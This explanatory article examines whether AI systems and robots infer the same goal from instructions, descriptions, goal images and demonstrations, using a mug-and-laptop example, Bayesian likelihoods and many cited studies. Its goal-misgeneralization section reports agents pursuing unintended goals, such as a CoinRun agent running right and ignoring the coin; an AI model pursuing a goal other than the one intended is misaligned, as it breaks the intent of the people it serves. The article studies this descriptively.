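# Whether AI Systems Infer the Same Goal from Instructions, Descriptions, Images and Demonstrations

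## Goals, specifications and what it means to infer the same goal

Goal specification is the problem of conveying to an AI system what a person wants from it. The person can give an instruction, which states in words what to do, or a description, which states what they want or value and leaves the action to the system. They can also provide a goal image, which shows how the world should look when the task is done, or a demonstration, which shows someone doing the task in a recording or a set of worked examples. Many chatbots, computer-using agents and robots accept more than one of these formats, but a system won't necessarily infer the same goal from each.

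For example, a person may want a robot to move a mug from a desk to a shelf without carrying it over the open laptop between them. The instruction could be, "Put the mug on the shelf, and don't carry it over the laptop." The description could be, "The mug belongs on the shelf, and no mug should ever be above the laptop." The goal image could be a photograph of the desk with the mug already on the shelf. The demonstration could be a video of a hand carrying the mug along the front edge of the desk, clear of the laptop, and then up to the shelf.

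The intent is what the person wants, including the constraint about the laptop. A constraint is a limit on how the system may reach the goal. Each of the four messages is a specification of that intent. The modality of a specification is the form it takes, such as text, speech, still image or video. The instruction and the description above are therefore different kinds of specification that share a modality.

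### Goals as sets of acceptable histories

Defining the goal only by its end state, the mug on the shelf, would leave out the requirement that the mug never pass above the laptop, because the end state doesn't show the route. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) model what a robot does as a trace, a sequence of actions and the states that follow, and define a task as a subset of all possible traces. For the mug, the subset contains every trace in which the mug ends on the shelf and is never above the laptop. The definition also covers tasks in which order matters. In one of their examples, a robot that enters a blue tile must touch a brown tile before it touches a yellow one. They call the subset a "specification". Since the question here is whether different messages lead to the same subset, it is clearer to call the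 subset the goal and use "specification" for the message.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also observe that a phrase such as "avoid lava" describes a different set of traces when the map changes. Comparing two goals therefore requires more than one scene. On a desk with no laptop, "on the shelf by any route" and "on the shelf but never over a laptop" allow the same histories, so no amount of observation on that desk can distinguish them.

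Much of the literature instead works with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step or to a whole history. These numbers can rank failures, whereas a set only divides histories into acceptable and unacceptable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid with a fire and a goal square. If the task is just to reach the goal quickly, walking into the fire and standing still forever are equally wrong. The paper therefore also treats tasks as orderings over trajectories. The standard reward function in reinforcement learning (training by reward) is Markov, meaning that the reward depends on the current step and not on the history before it. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks fit no such function. In one of their cases, there are two states with two actions in each, which gives four possible policies, and the designer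 accepts three of them. Any Markov reward that makes those three optimal also makes the fourth optimal.

In the mug example, a reward for the mug being on the shelf and a heavy penalty for each moment it is above the laptop would work as well as the set. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) survey agents that set their own goals. Their definition of a goal falls between a set and a reward, combining constraints on one or several consecutive states with a function that measures progress. They add that an image tends to impose very strict constraints, while language can express much looser ones.

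### Specifications as evidence

A specification seldom fixes a goal outright. It is evidence about the goal, and Bayes' rule describes how evidence should shift belief:

P(goal | message, modality) ∝ P(message | goal, modality) × P(goal)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a goal given the message. P(goal) is the prior, the probability of that goal before any message. The prior can reflect, for example, that most people do not care which route a mug takes. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that a person with this goal, communicating in this modality, would produce exactly this message. The likelihood depends on the modality because, for example, a person who can send only a photograph cannot show a route. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying the likelihood by the prior for every candidate goal, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products,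 gives the probabilities.

Suppose there are three candidate goals, all of which require putting the mug on the shelf. The first rules out moving it over the laptop, the second allows any route, and the third requires moving it along the front edge of the desk, wherever the laptop is.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Instruction: likelihood → posterior | Goal image: likelihood → posterior | Demonstration: likelihood → posterior |
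|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never over the laptop | 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.94 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Any route | 0.60 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.23 |
| Front edge only | 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.80 → 0.31 |

For the instruction, the products are 0.150, 0.006 and 0.003, which sum to 0.159, so the posterior probability of the first goal is 0.150 / 0.159, or 0.94. It is this high because hardly anyone mentions a laptop that doesn't matter to them. The photograph would look the same under all three goals, so the posterior equals the prior, and the most probable goal allows the robot to swing the mug over the keyboard. The film makes "any route" unlikely, since a person with that goal would probably have reached straight across, but there is still a real chance that the front edge was part of the goal.

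Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply a general recipe for the likelihoods. They treat every message as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less so as to get the best result by their own reward function. A sentence is not something a robot does, so it has no reward of its own. A "grounding function", ψ, therefore translates each option into robot behaviour. For a person with reward function r, the probability of option c is

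P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′, and r takes its average value if an option stands for several behaviours. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random and the message carries no information. As β grows without limit, the choice turns into a hard constraint: the behaviour behind the message must earn at least as much reward as the behaviour behind any alternative.

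For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, and each stands for itself. For language, the options are the sentences the person could have used, and each stands for all the trajectories consistent with it. Jeon and colleagues do not list goal images, but they do include the state in which a robot finds the world, which they ground in every human history that could have led to it. A goal image can be treated similarly, as standing for all the histories that end in the scene it shows, including those that pass over the laptop.

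Much of what an instruction reveals about a person's goal comes from what they could have said but didn't. Linguists call drawing such inferences pragmatic reasoning. Jeon and colleagues consider the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys it, but standing still is the wrong reading because a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so.

The same logic applies to the choice of format, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice. The formula above uses a single prior for every modality, so it makes the doubtful assumption that the decision to send a photograph is no evidence about the goal. If people who care about the route send a bare photograph half as often as people who do not, receiving one should raise the probability of "any route" from 60% to 75%. Several messages can be combined by multiplying their likelihoods, provided the messages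 are independent given the goal. With both the instruction and the film, the probability of "never over the laptop" rises to 95%.

The framework's weak point is that nobody observes the options. Jeon and colleagues concede that a system may get them wrong and so infer a worse reward function. Suppose that a lamp just out of frame blocked the direct route during filming. The front edge was then the only way to go, and a robot that does not know about the lamp will infer a rule about laptops that nobody holds. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the set of options for demonstrations is huge and possibly infinite, so the sum in the formula can't be computed without approximation. Researchers still use the framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback in this form, including ratings, corrections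 and a "descriptive" kind that assigns a value to a particular state and action.

The whole calculation is feasible in a small enough world, and its results match people's judgments. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Tan and colleagues, 2023) uses mazes with locked doors and matching keys, in which a human and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four coloured gems. The human first makes a request, such as asking for the blue key. The model starts with equal priors on the gems, uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how probable the request would be under each, and then multiplies in the probability of every move. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human observers. Adding the request made the inference faster and more certain than using moves alone, and the moves resolved ambiguities in the request. However, the model considered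 only four candidate goals, which specified which gem the human would pick up but not how.

### Two causes of disagreement

Suppose the robot avoids the laptop after the instruction but crosses it after the photograph. One possible cause is that the photograph lacks information the instruction contains, so that even an ideal reader, with the right likelihoods and unlimited time to compute, would reach different conclusions from the two. The other is that both carry the same information but the robot interprets them differently.

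By Bayes' rule, two specifications are equivalent, meaning they give exactly the same information about the goal, if their likelihoods are proportional across all the candidate goals. If one message is half as probable as the other under every candidate, that factor cancels in normalization and the posteriors are the same. A photograph of a sticky note with the written instruction on it should pass this test against the typed text, but the photograph of the tidy desk fails it. A system shows cross-modal agreement if it infers the same goal from equivalent specifications in different modalities, however the agreement is measured. If the specifications are not equivalent, inferring the same goal from both may be a mistake.

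The test's result depends on which candidate goals are listed. If one of them requires the mug's handle to face the wall, any picture that shows the handle will support different goals from a sentence that never mentions it. Pictures and films usually leave some details open and fix others by accident. The photograph of the mug underspecifies the intent, because it fits several goals that differ in ways the person cares about. It also overspecifies the intent, because it fixes details the person does not care about, such as the angle of the handle.

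The psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon drew this distinction in 1978 in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*. He called two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other, and computationally equivalent if the same inferences also take about the same effort. A line drawing of a wire cube that seems to flip between two orientations is not informationally equivalent to either three-dimensional reading, because the drawing can be constructed from either reading but neither reading can be constructed from the drawing. His other example is a rectangle cut by two lines, represented in three ways that contain the same information. Finding out whether the lines cross takes a proof if the rectangle is described by axioms and a verbal statement, a pair of equations if it is given in coordinates, and only a glance if it is sketched.

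Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, argue that the difference between representations depends as much on the reader as on what is on the page. Someone fluent in Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman letters will struggle to read Russian in Roman letters, even though the transcription loses no information. A model that learned most of its reasoning from text is in a similar position when it has to reason from an image.

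Each cause can operate alone. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume an idealised learner and a perfectly rational teacher, so the learner cannot misread the feedback. The types of feedback still narrowed the set of candidate reward functions by different amounts. With five queries of one type, demonstrations left the fewest candidates and emergency stops left the most. With unlimited queries, pairwise comparisons between trajectories left fewer than demonstrations did. Even unlimited feedback left some ambiguity if it all came from one environment, since a single environment may not include the situations that would distinguish the remaining candidates.

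*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that process both text and images, giving them the same content as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. None answered consistently across the formats, even after the researchers controlled for errors in recognising the text. The models were answering questions rather than pursuing goals, so the result applies to the mug example only by analogy. It does show that giving a reader the same information in different formats does not guarantee the same answer.

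### Three failures that look alike

A robot that carries a mug over a laptop may have failed in one of three ways. It may have misperceived the message or the scene, for example by mistaking the laptop for a tray. It may have perceived both correctly but inferred the wrong goal, one that allows any route. Or it may have inferred the right goal but failed to carry it out because its arm drifted. All three failures look the same to a bystander and receive a zero when scored by task completion.

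Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, show how much it can matter to separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. They tested vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, on visual puzzles whose rule the solver must infer from a few examples. They divided the task into perceiving the examples, inferring the rule, perceiving the test case and applying the rule. They then read the models' reasoning and attributed each wrong answer to the earliest step that went wrong. About 80% of the failures were perceptual. This method can undercount errors in later steps, since a model that misread the examples might have missed the rule anyway. But the models did better when they first described each picture in words, and almost all of the gain came from fewer perceptual errors.

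A robot can move skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a specification and produce robot movements. When told to put a plate on a cabinet, one model neatly put a bowl there instead, as in its training demonstrations. Across 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes, 69% of runs followed a behaviour from training, and only 4% produced incoherent movement. In nine trials, the researchers swapped the objects' positions and also shifted them. Sight and motor control were both working in these trials, because the arm adjusted to the shift every time, but it always went for the wrong object.

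A robot can also understand a goal and fail to carry it out. In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated two-armed robot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about the rules correctly but completed 20% of the corresponding tasks. A correct verbal answer does not prove that the robot's movements were aimed at the same goal, so it also helps to move the laptop and repeat the trial. A robot that treats any route as acceptable will pass over the laptop whenever the shortest path leads there, whereas one that is trying to avoid the laptop but moves inaccurately will miss in scattered directions.

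### Goal misgeneralization

The wrong-goal failure is called goal misgeneralization when it arises from training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as a case where a system in a new situation is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

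"Goal" has a purely behavioural sense here. Shah and colleagues do not require that the system represent a goal internally or desire anything. The inferred goal is whatever best explains what the system does across situations after it receives a specification. An observer finds it by the same rule that the system should apply to the person. Langosco and colleagues, for example, compute a posterior over reward functions from the agent's trajectories. The observer also faces the same ambiguity as the system. The CoinRun agent's behaviour could be explained by either "move right" or "move to the wall at the end of the level" until further experiments favoured "move right".

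The capability condition, which Shah and colleagues added to the earlier definition, excludes failures caused by incompetence alone, but it is hard to verify. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well.

They found a case that involved no reward training. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. The written instruction in the prompt was to give the value once it knew all the variables. Given 6 + 2, the model asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned from the examples to ask at least one question first. The number of unknowns had been a shortcut, a cue that fits the right behaviour in training or in the examples but is not part of the intent. Confirming that the examples caused the error would require a second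 trial with only the written rule.

That second trial is needed to call a misgeneralization specific to a modality, meaning that the system learns an unintended goal or rule from one modality but not from another. Suppose that in nearly all of the robot's training videos people carried things along the front edge of a table, while its training texts mentioned obstacles in every position. The person now films three trips with the laptop in three different places, each by a different safe route, so that an ideal reader would reject the rule "front edge only". The laptop is then placed on the front edge. After the written instruction, the robot takes the mug round the back. After the films, it follows the front edge and carries the mug over the keyboard. Its success with text shows that it can do the intended task on that desk, which meets the capability condition without any tuning. If the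 person had filmed only the original trip, the same mistake would have been partly due to the limited evidence in the film, since even the ideal reader would give "front edge only" a 31% chance on that evidence.

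## What a goal image leaves out and what it adds by accident

The photograph of the mug on the shelf gave no information about the laptop, and it specified an angle for the handle, although the person did not care which way the handle pointed. How much harm these faults do depends on how the system uses the picture.

### How a system acts on a picture

In the simplest design, an encoder (a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers) converts both the current camera view and the goal image. The system measures the distance between the two lists, predicts how each available action would change that distance, and takes the action that reduces it most. It repeats these steps with each new camera view until the distance is close to zero.

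Many robots act on a goal image without calculating its distance from the current scene. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy called RT-Goal-Image, a network that maps what a robot sees to what it does. Its input is the goal image joined to the last six camera frames. A vision network encodes these images together, and a second network outputs the next movement of the arm or the base. The training data were about 80,000 recordings of people steering the robot by remote control. They used the last frame of each recording as its goal image and trained the policy to predict what the operator did at each moment. Since the operator's next move depended on what still had to change, the policy can learn to compare the current scene with the goal image without anyone defining a distance.

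Using the last frame of a demonstration as the goal discards much of the operator's intent. If the operator steered around a laptop, the frame shows where the mug ended up but not the detour. The detour affects training only as one more example of how operators tend to move the arm. When the robot later receives a new photograph, the photograph specifies the destination, and the operators' habits act as a Bayesian prior over routes.

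Encoding the image can lose more information, such as an object too small for the network to register. The system also has to weight the differences between the current scene and the goal image, because only some of them matter to the person and the image doesn't show which.

### Eighteen histories with one ending

Suppose a person wants three mugs put away in a particular drawer of a closed three-drawer cabinet. The robot carries one mug at a time and shuts the drawer after each. It can take the mugs in 3! = 6 orders and put them all in any one of the 3 drawers, so there are 18 ways to do the task. All 18 end in the same picture, a bare desk beside a closed cabinet. If the person cares only about the drawer, 6 of the 18 are acceptable, and a robot that picks at random will be right a third of the time. If they also want the mug they use every morning to go in last, so they can use it until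 then, only 2 are acceptable.

The count is low. It assumes that the mugs must go in the same drawer; if each could go in any drawer, there would be 3! × 3³ = 162 histories. It also treats all routes between the desk and the cabinet as one, and assumes that the mugs are in the cabinet, though the desk would look just as bare if they had gone in the bin.

In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed a standard task for robotics research, in which a robot must bring a room from a starting state into any one of a set of acceptable end states. An image is one way to specify that set. They point out that a picture leaves open where objects outside it should be, and makes it hard to ask for one object to be inside another. They say that language is typically underspecified too.

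Their definition of success doesn't cover the states between the start and the end. A robot that carried the mug over the laptop would therefore have completed the task, whether its goal came as a picture or as a sentence. If the definition were widened to cover the laptop, a sentence could include an instruction to keep the mug away from it, but a picture of the end state could not. The picture also may not show that the person wants the shelf wiped before the mug goes on it, because a shelf that was already clean looks the same afterwards as one the robot wiped. A sorting rule based on a criterion the camera cannot see, like the hidden-criterion rules in ICLWorld, may leave no visible trace either.

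Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) encountered the hidden drawer problem in practice in *FoAM*. Their robots had to put an object into a locker with several compartments, but the goal image showed neither the object nor which compartment it was in. The researchers compared policies that received text, a goal image or both, on a simulated two-armed robot with a single head-mounted camera. The policies learned from 50 demonstrations of each task and were tested in 50 trials per task.

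| Policy | Goal given as | Locker tasks | Coloured-block tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAKU | Text | 25% | 47% | 0% |
| MT-ACT | Text | 32% | 71% | 0% |
| Gimg-ACT | Image | 23% | 39% | 45% |
| FoAM without foresight | Text and image | 51% | 81% | 11% |
| FoAM | Text and image | 85% | 91% | 66% |

The hidden compartment can't fully explain the poor results on the lockers. The image-only policy did worst, as one would expect if it had to guess the compartment, but the text-only policies were barely better, even though instructions in this benchmark specify such choices, for example by naming the bottom, middle or top drawer. Foresight also raised success from 51% to 85%. It trains the policy to predict what the scene will look like after its actions, with a penalty when the prediction differs from the goal image. This happens only during training, so policies trained with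 and without foresight receive the same text and goal image when they act. Much of the difficulty must therefore have been in learning to use the specification and in carrying out the movements.

The coloured blocks are a clearer example of missing information. In some of those tasks, the starting scene and the goal image are identical, so a robot that compares them finds no change to make. Gimg-ACT succeeded 39% of the time there, compared with 71% for MT-ACT, a text-only policy of nearly the same size.

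### One state out of many acceptable ones

The sentence "the mug is on the shelf" is true of many arrangements of the room. A photograph shows only one of them, with particular lighting and clutter and every visible object in an exact position. A goal image therefore specifies the outcome too narrowly, and because it shows only the end state, it also places too few limits on how to reach it.

A system that matches pixels will treat accidental details of the goal image as part of its target. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255, and the system adds up the squared differences. A mug in the wrong place makes about 400 pixels wrong, 200 where it is and 200 where it should be. If each is off by 100 levels, the total is 400 × 100², or 4 million. Now suppose the photograph was taken in the morning and the robot starts work in the evening, when every pixel is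 20 levels darker. That adds 10,000 × 20², which is also 4 million. Switching on a lamp to restore the morning brightness would therefore reduce the error as much as moving the mug to the right place.

Trained encoders are usually less literal, because they respond to objects more than to brightness. An ideal reader would ignore the lighting entirely. Every photograph is taken in some light, whatever the person wants done with the mug, so the lighting is equally probable under every candidate goal and cancels out of Bayes' rule. A robot that tries to reproduce the lighting has therefore misread the evidence. Exact positions are harder to interpret, because if the photograph shows the mug five centimetres from a plate, the person may have measured the gap or never noticed it, and even an ideal reader could be left unsure.

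Sundaresan and colleagues found behaviour that fits this account. They tested RT-Goal-Image on six skills, such as moving one object near another or closing a drawer, with 15 scenes for each. They compared it with RT-1, which learned from the same recordings but took written instructions. RT-Goal-Image often kept regrasping and repositioning objects that were already roughly where they belonged. Sundaresan and colleagues call this excessive retrying and attribute it to too much attention to pixel-level detail. It occurred in 7% to 40% of runs, depending on the skill. RT-1 did it in 6% of runs on one skill and never on the other five.

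They then added five to nine irrelevant objects to the scene. Excessive retrying rose to 67% of runs, and the robot often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. Sundaresan and colleagues explain this result by noting that the crowded scenes differed from what the robot had seen in training. An unfamiliar scene could make a robot repeat actions without pursuing anything in particular, so the result doesn't establish that the robot was trying to remove clutter that the photograph did not show.

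On one of the six skills, standing a can upright, RT-Goal-Image instead matched too little of the picture. It tended to move the can to the right spot and stop, leaving it on its side, even though the picture plainly showed an upright can. Adding information to the specification would not have helped. RT-Goal-Image still scored better on precision, measured as the distance in pixels between where the object's centre was and where it should have been. Its average error on this skill was 4.2 pixels, against 7.8 for RT-1, which did stand the cans up.

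Retrying can undo finished work or knock objects off the table, so the retry rate partly indicates how much damage a robot does on the way to its goal. It doesn't measure how often the robot breaks constraints, because nobody had told the robot what to leave alone. The success rates in *FoAM* don't measure this either. To measure it, researchers would need to put the laptop on the desk, give the robot the same photograph from many starting positions, and count how often the mug passes over the keyboard. A robot with only the photograph will probably carry the mug over the keyboard about as often as its training habits take it that way.

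### Where a picture is more precise than a sentence

In many tasks the person wants an exact layout, so it helps that a picture shows only one. Sundaresan and colleagues give the example of setting a table. The instruction "Put the utensils, the napkin, and the plate on the table" doesn't specify any distances, and adding them in words takes a phrase like "2cm to the right of the plate" for each item.

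*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates a video of human hands doing a task, together with hand movements that a robot could copy. In one example, the instruction is to stand two red blocks on a base. The instruction doesn't specify how far apart the blocks should be, but a goal image does. In a longer construction task, a new goal image for each stage kept the blocks in their intended arrangement, while small errors accumulated in the run without goal images.

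These are single illustrations, and in the same paper two rival video models did worse with a goal image than without one. A vision-language model rated the generated videos from 1 to 5. On adherence to the instruction, Cosmos 3-Nano fell from 2.82 to 2.70 and Wan2.2 from 3.12 to 2.85, while the model built by Wu and colleagues scored 3.74 with a goal image. A picture of the blocks shows their spacing, but this helps only if the model can use that information.

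Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, added goal images to a robot policy for the same reason, that instructions often leave the layout and the end state open. They report that one policy, with its weights frozen, produces different outcomes when only the goal image changes. After further training, it also follows goal images taken from a person's point of view, with human hands in place of the robot's. The frozen-weights result is better evidence that the image controls the outcome than their comparison of two models. In that comparison, on a simulated benchmark with randomised scenes, the policy with goal images succeeded in 84.6% of trials and their language-only policy in 68.9%. However, the policy with goal images also trained on robot data before the final round of training and used a different underlying network, so the images may not explain the difference.

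Pictures can also specify things the robot has no words for. In its unseen tasks, *FoAM* changed green blocks to purple and blue ones to black. Both text-only policies failed every trial, while the image-only policy succeeded in 45%. Pictures are therefore useful for specifying layout and unfamiliar objects, but they don't help with the drawer or the laptop, which no photograph of the finished desk can show, however well the system reads it.

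### Pictures that a model makes from the instruction

Goal images can be hard to obtain because a person seldom has a photograph of a scene that doesn't exist yet. A common solution is to give an image-editing model the instruction and the current camera view and have it generate an image of the finished scene. The robot's policy then uses that image as its goal.

A picture made in this way can't contain anything about the person's intent that the instruction and the view did not. Once those two are known, the probability that the generator paints a given picture is the same whatever the person really wants:

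P(picture | goal, instruction, view) = P(picture | instruction, view)

The picture is equally likely under every candidate goal, so it should not change an ideal reader's beliefs about which goal is meant. If the instruction did not mention the spacing of the blocks, the generator filled it in, and the spacing in the picture may not be part of the goal.

Generated pictures can still help. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, tested them in a simulated environment called CALVIN, using GR-MG, an existing policy that takes both text and a goal image. They kept the policy fixed and varied its goal. GR-MG succeeded in 59.0% of single-step tasks with the instruction alone and 73.1% when it also had a picture from their best generator, about the same as with a true picture of the finished scene (73.6%). The generated picture helped much more on chains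 of five steps, where GR-MG succeeded in 30.9% with it and 0.2% with the instruction alone.

The picture added no information from the person, so the improvement must have another source. One is the generator's training, which taught it how such scenes usually end. Another is that the policy can act more easily on a target shown in an image than on one it has to work out from a sentence. This is Simon's computational difference between representations with the same content. Some of the gap may also be an artefact, because a policy designed for both inputs could do unusually badly when one is missing.

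Across nine image generators, task success was higher when the goal images showed the right object moved to the right place, with rank correlations of about 0.9 for GR-MG. Photorealism was a poor predictor of success. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image made more realistic pictures than the generator that Chatterjee and colleagues built, but GR-MG completed only 4.4% of five-step chains when it used Gemini's pictures.

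Their generator, SGE-Goal, first marks where the objects to be moved are, then marks where they should end up, and then paints the scene. Training penalises it for altering anything outside the marked regions. This removes much of the accidental detail, because the goal image keeps the room's current lighting and clutter. The image still specifies an exact final position, which the generator now sets. If the generator moves the wrong mug, the robot gets a clear image of the wrong goal.

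Ma and colleagues guarded against such errors when they trained their policy for the simulated benchmark. A second model checked each generated picture for the right object, destination and arm, and for an unchanged background, and sent back any that failed. They acknowledge that this model checked for consistency with the instruction but not whether the scene was physically possible.

### Video goals

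Batra and colleagues suggest extending the goal image to a video goal, a sequence of images of the end state from camera positions chosen to remove the ambiguity. The video shows the finished room but none of the actions that produced it. If it includes a view inside each drawer, it cuts the 18 possible histories to 6 by showing which drawer holds the mugs. It doesn't show the order in which the mugs went in, since the robot could have put each one anywhere in the drawer at any point in the sequence. It also leaves the route open, and it specifies even more accidental detail than a single image because each new view has its own clutter.

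By contrast, pictures of the intermediate stages, like those Wu and colleagues used for their blocks, show the order but not the drawer. A photograph taken after each mug has gone, with the drawers shut, shows which mugs remain on the desk. These photographs cut the 18 histories to 3, one for each drawer. Adding the tour leaves only one history, though the mug can still travel over the laptop between photographs.

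Another proposal from Batra and colleagues addresses accidental detail. The robot explores the room in its finished state, for example a clean kitchen, before someone disturbs it. They suggest that it could also explore rooms that do not meet the goal, to work out which features matter. If the kitchen counts as clean by day and by night but never with plates in the sink, the robot can infer that the plates matter and the light does not. However, someone has to supply the contrasting rooms, and the robot can learn only about the features that happen to vary in them.

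### Sketches

A person who draws the goal can leave out what doesn't matter. To train a policy on drawings, Sundaresan and colleagues sketched 500 final frames from the robot recordings by hand. They used these sketches, with a larger public set of line drawings, to train a network that turns photographs into sketches. They then used this network to convert the final frames of the whole dataset. When training the policy, they mixed plain sketches with coloured ones, edge-detected images and unaltered photographs so that it would cope with different amounts of detail.

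With sketches instead of photographs, excessive retrying in the cluttered scenes fell from 67% of runs to 13%, and the average error in position fell from 8.0 pixels to 4.8. Sketches also helped where words were ambiguous, such as an instruction to move an apple near an orange when there was more than one orange. Across a set of such cases, the sketch policy's error was 4.5 pixels, compared with 8.0 for RT-1.

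An object missing from a sketch may be absent from the desired scene or merely irrelevant, whereas one missing from a photograph is absent. A sketch is therefore a poor way to ask a robot to take something away. Precision also depends on how the sketch is drawn. People who compared the robot's results with the goal gave scores of around 4 out of 7 when the sketch was freehand and nearly 7 when someone had traced it over an image. A sketch of the finished desk also shows only the end state, so all 18 histories remain possible. Sundaresan and colleagues mention a different kind of drawing, in which the person traces the path of the arm over the camera image. That would show the route, at least as it appears from the camera, but not the desired scene.

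### Adding words to the picture

Text can supply most of what the picture lacks. The instruction "Top drawer, with the morning mug last" reduces the 18 histories to the 2 that the person would accept, and one more clause covers the laptop. The photograph can then specify the layout. The text could also list which parts of the picture the robot should ignore, but someone has to think to mention them.

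Evidence is mixed on whether systems combine text and images well. On the lockers in *FoAM*, the policy given both scored 51% without foresight, compared with 23% for the image-only policy and 32% for the better of the two text-only policies. On the blocks in new colours, the same combination scored 11%, compared with 45% for the image-only policy. The policy had probably come to depend on colour words it knew, so an unfamiliar word interfered with its use of the picture. With foresight the combination scored 66%, so the interference isn't inevitable. In real-robot tests of placing a bitter melon on the bottom or middle layer of a locker, the text-only policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, text and image without foresight in 12, and the full system in 14. Liu and colleagues give no score for the image-only policy in these tests, explaining that the ambiguous picture made it hard for that policy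 to select the right task reliably.

Chatterjee and colleagues directly compared goal images with and without text. They trained Octo, a general robot policy, further on CALVIN. Each training example came with either a goal image or an instruction, chosen with equal probability. On 1,087 single-step test tasks, the policy succeeded 36.2% of the time when given only a true picture of the finished scene, and 50.1% when also given the instruction.

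Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the policy largely ignores the picture when it has a correct instruction, even though the two sources seem to complement each other when the pictures are accurate. Replacing the true pictures with those of the weakest generator cut success from 36.2% to 15.6% when the policy had only pictures, but from 50.1% to just 45.3% when it also had the instruction. A person who gives such a robot a photograph to show the layout and a sentence to specify the drawer may therefore get the right drawer but the wrong layout.

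## What demonstrations and sentences leave open

A film of someone putting the mug away shows the route, which a photograph of the finished desk cannot. The robot still has to infer why the person took that route. If the hand carries the mug around the laptop, the person may want mugs kept away from laptops, may reach along the front of the desk out of habit, or may have gone that way by chance. The robot should keep mugs away from laptops at the next desk only if the first explanation is correct.

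### Many rewards for one path

Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard way to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies it to almost the same scene, in which a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a laptop and a person. The usual version uses the formula of Jeon and colleagues with β set to 1, which assumes that people are more likely to take better paths but do not always take the best one. The learning program adjusts the reward function in small steps until the demonstrated paths are as probable as it can make them.

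Very different reward functions can make the same path equally probable. Suppose that a route earns *a* points for staying clear of the laptop and *b* points for following the front edge. If the only routes are straight across, which earns nothing, and round the front, which earns *a* + *b*, the probability of the front route is exp(*a* + *b*) / (exp(*a* + *b*) + 1), which depends only on the sum. Someone with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 goes round the front 95% of the time, and so does someone with *a* = 0 and *b* = 3. A thousand films of this desk would give an accurate estimate of *a* + *b*, but wouldn't show how the total is divided between them.

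A route round the back, which clears the laptop but avoids the front edge, makes the two people distinguishable:

| What the person values | Straight across | Round the front | Round the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying clear of the laptop (*a* = 3, *b* = 0) | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Following the front edge (*a* = 0, *b* = 3) | 5% | 91% | 5% |
| Neither (*a* = 0, *b* = 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

One film of the front route now favours the front edge over the laptop by nearly two to one, because someone who cared only about the laptop would have gone round the back half the time. Three such films make chance an unlikely explanation, but they also raise the odds for the front edge to more than six to one. If the person cares about the laptop and uses the front edge out of habit, each extra film takes the robot further from what the person intends. The formula has no term for habit, so the method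 treats any regularity as something the person values. One film of each safe route favours the laptop by nearly six to one, so two varied films are more useful here than any number of identical ones.

### Showing and doing

The formula also assumes that the person is simply doing the task. Someone who wants the robot to learn may choose a route for what it reveals. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model such a teacher as someone who imagines an observer. The observer assumes ordinary behaviour and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from a path. The teacher then favours paths that would lead this observer to the right answer:

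P(teacher shows τ | r) ∝ P(observer infers r | τ)^α

Here τ is a path and r is the reward function. The number α measures how strongly the teacher prefers the clearest path; when α is zero, the teacher chooses at random. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching someone what even numbers are. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are both correct examples, but a learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

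In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing only their moves. The showing group took the more revealing route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group, even though reaching the goal was enough to identify it.

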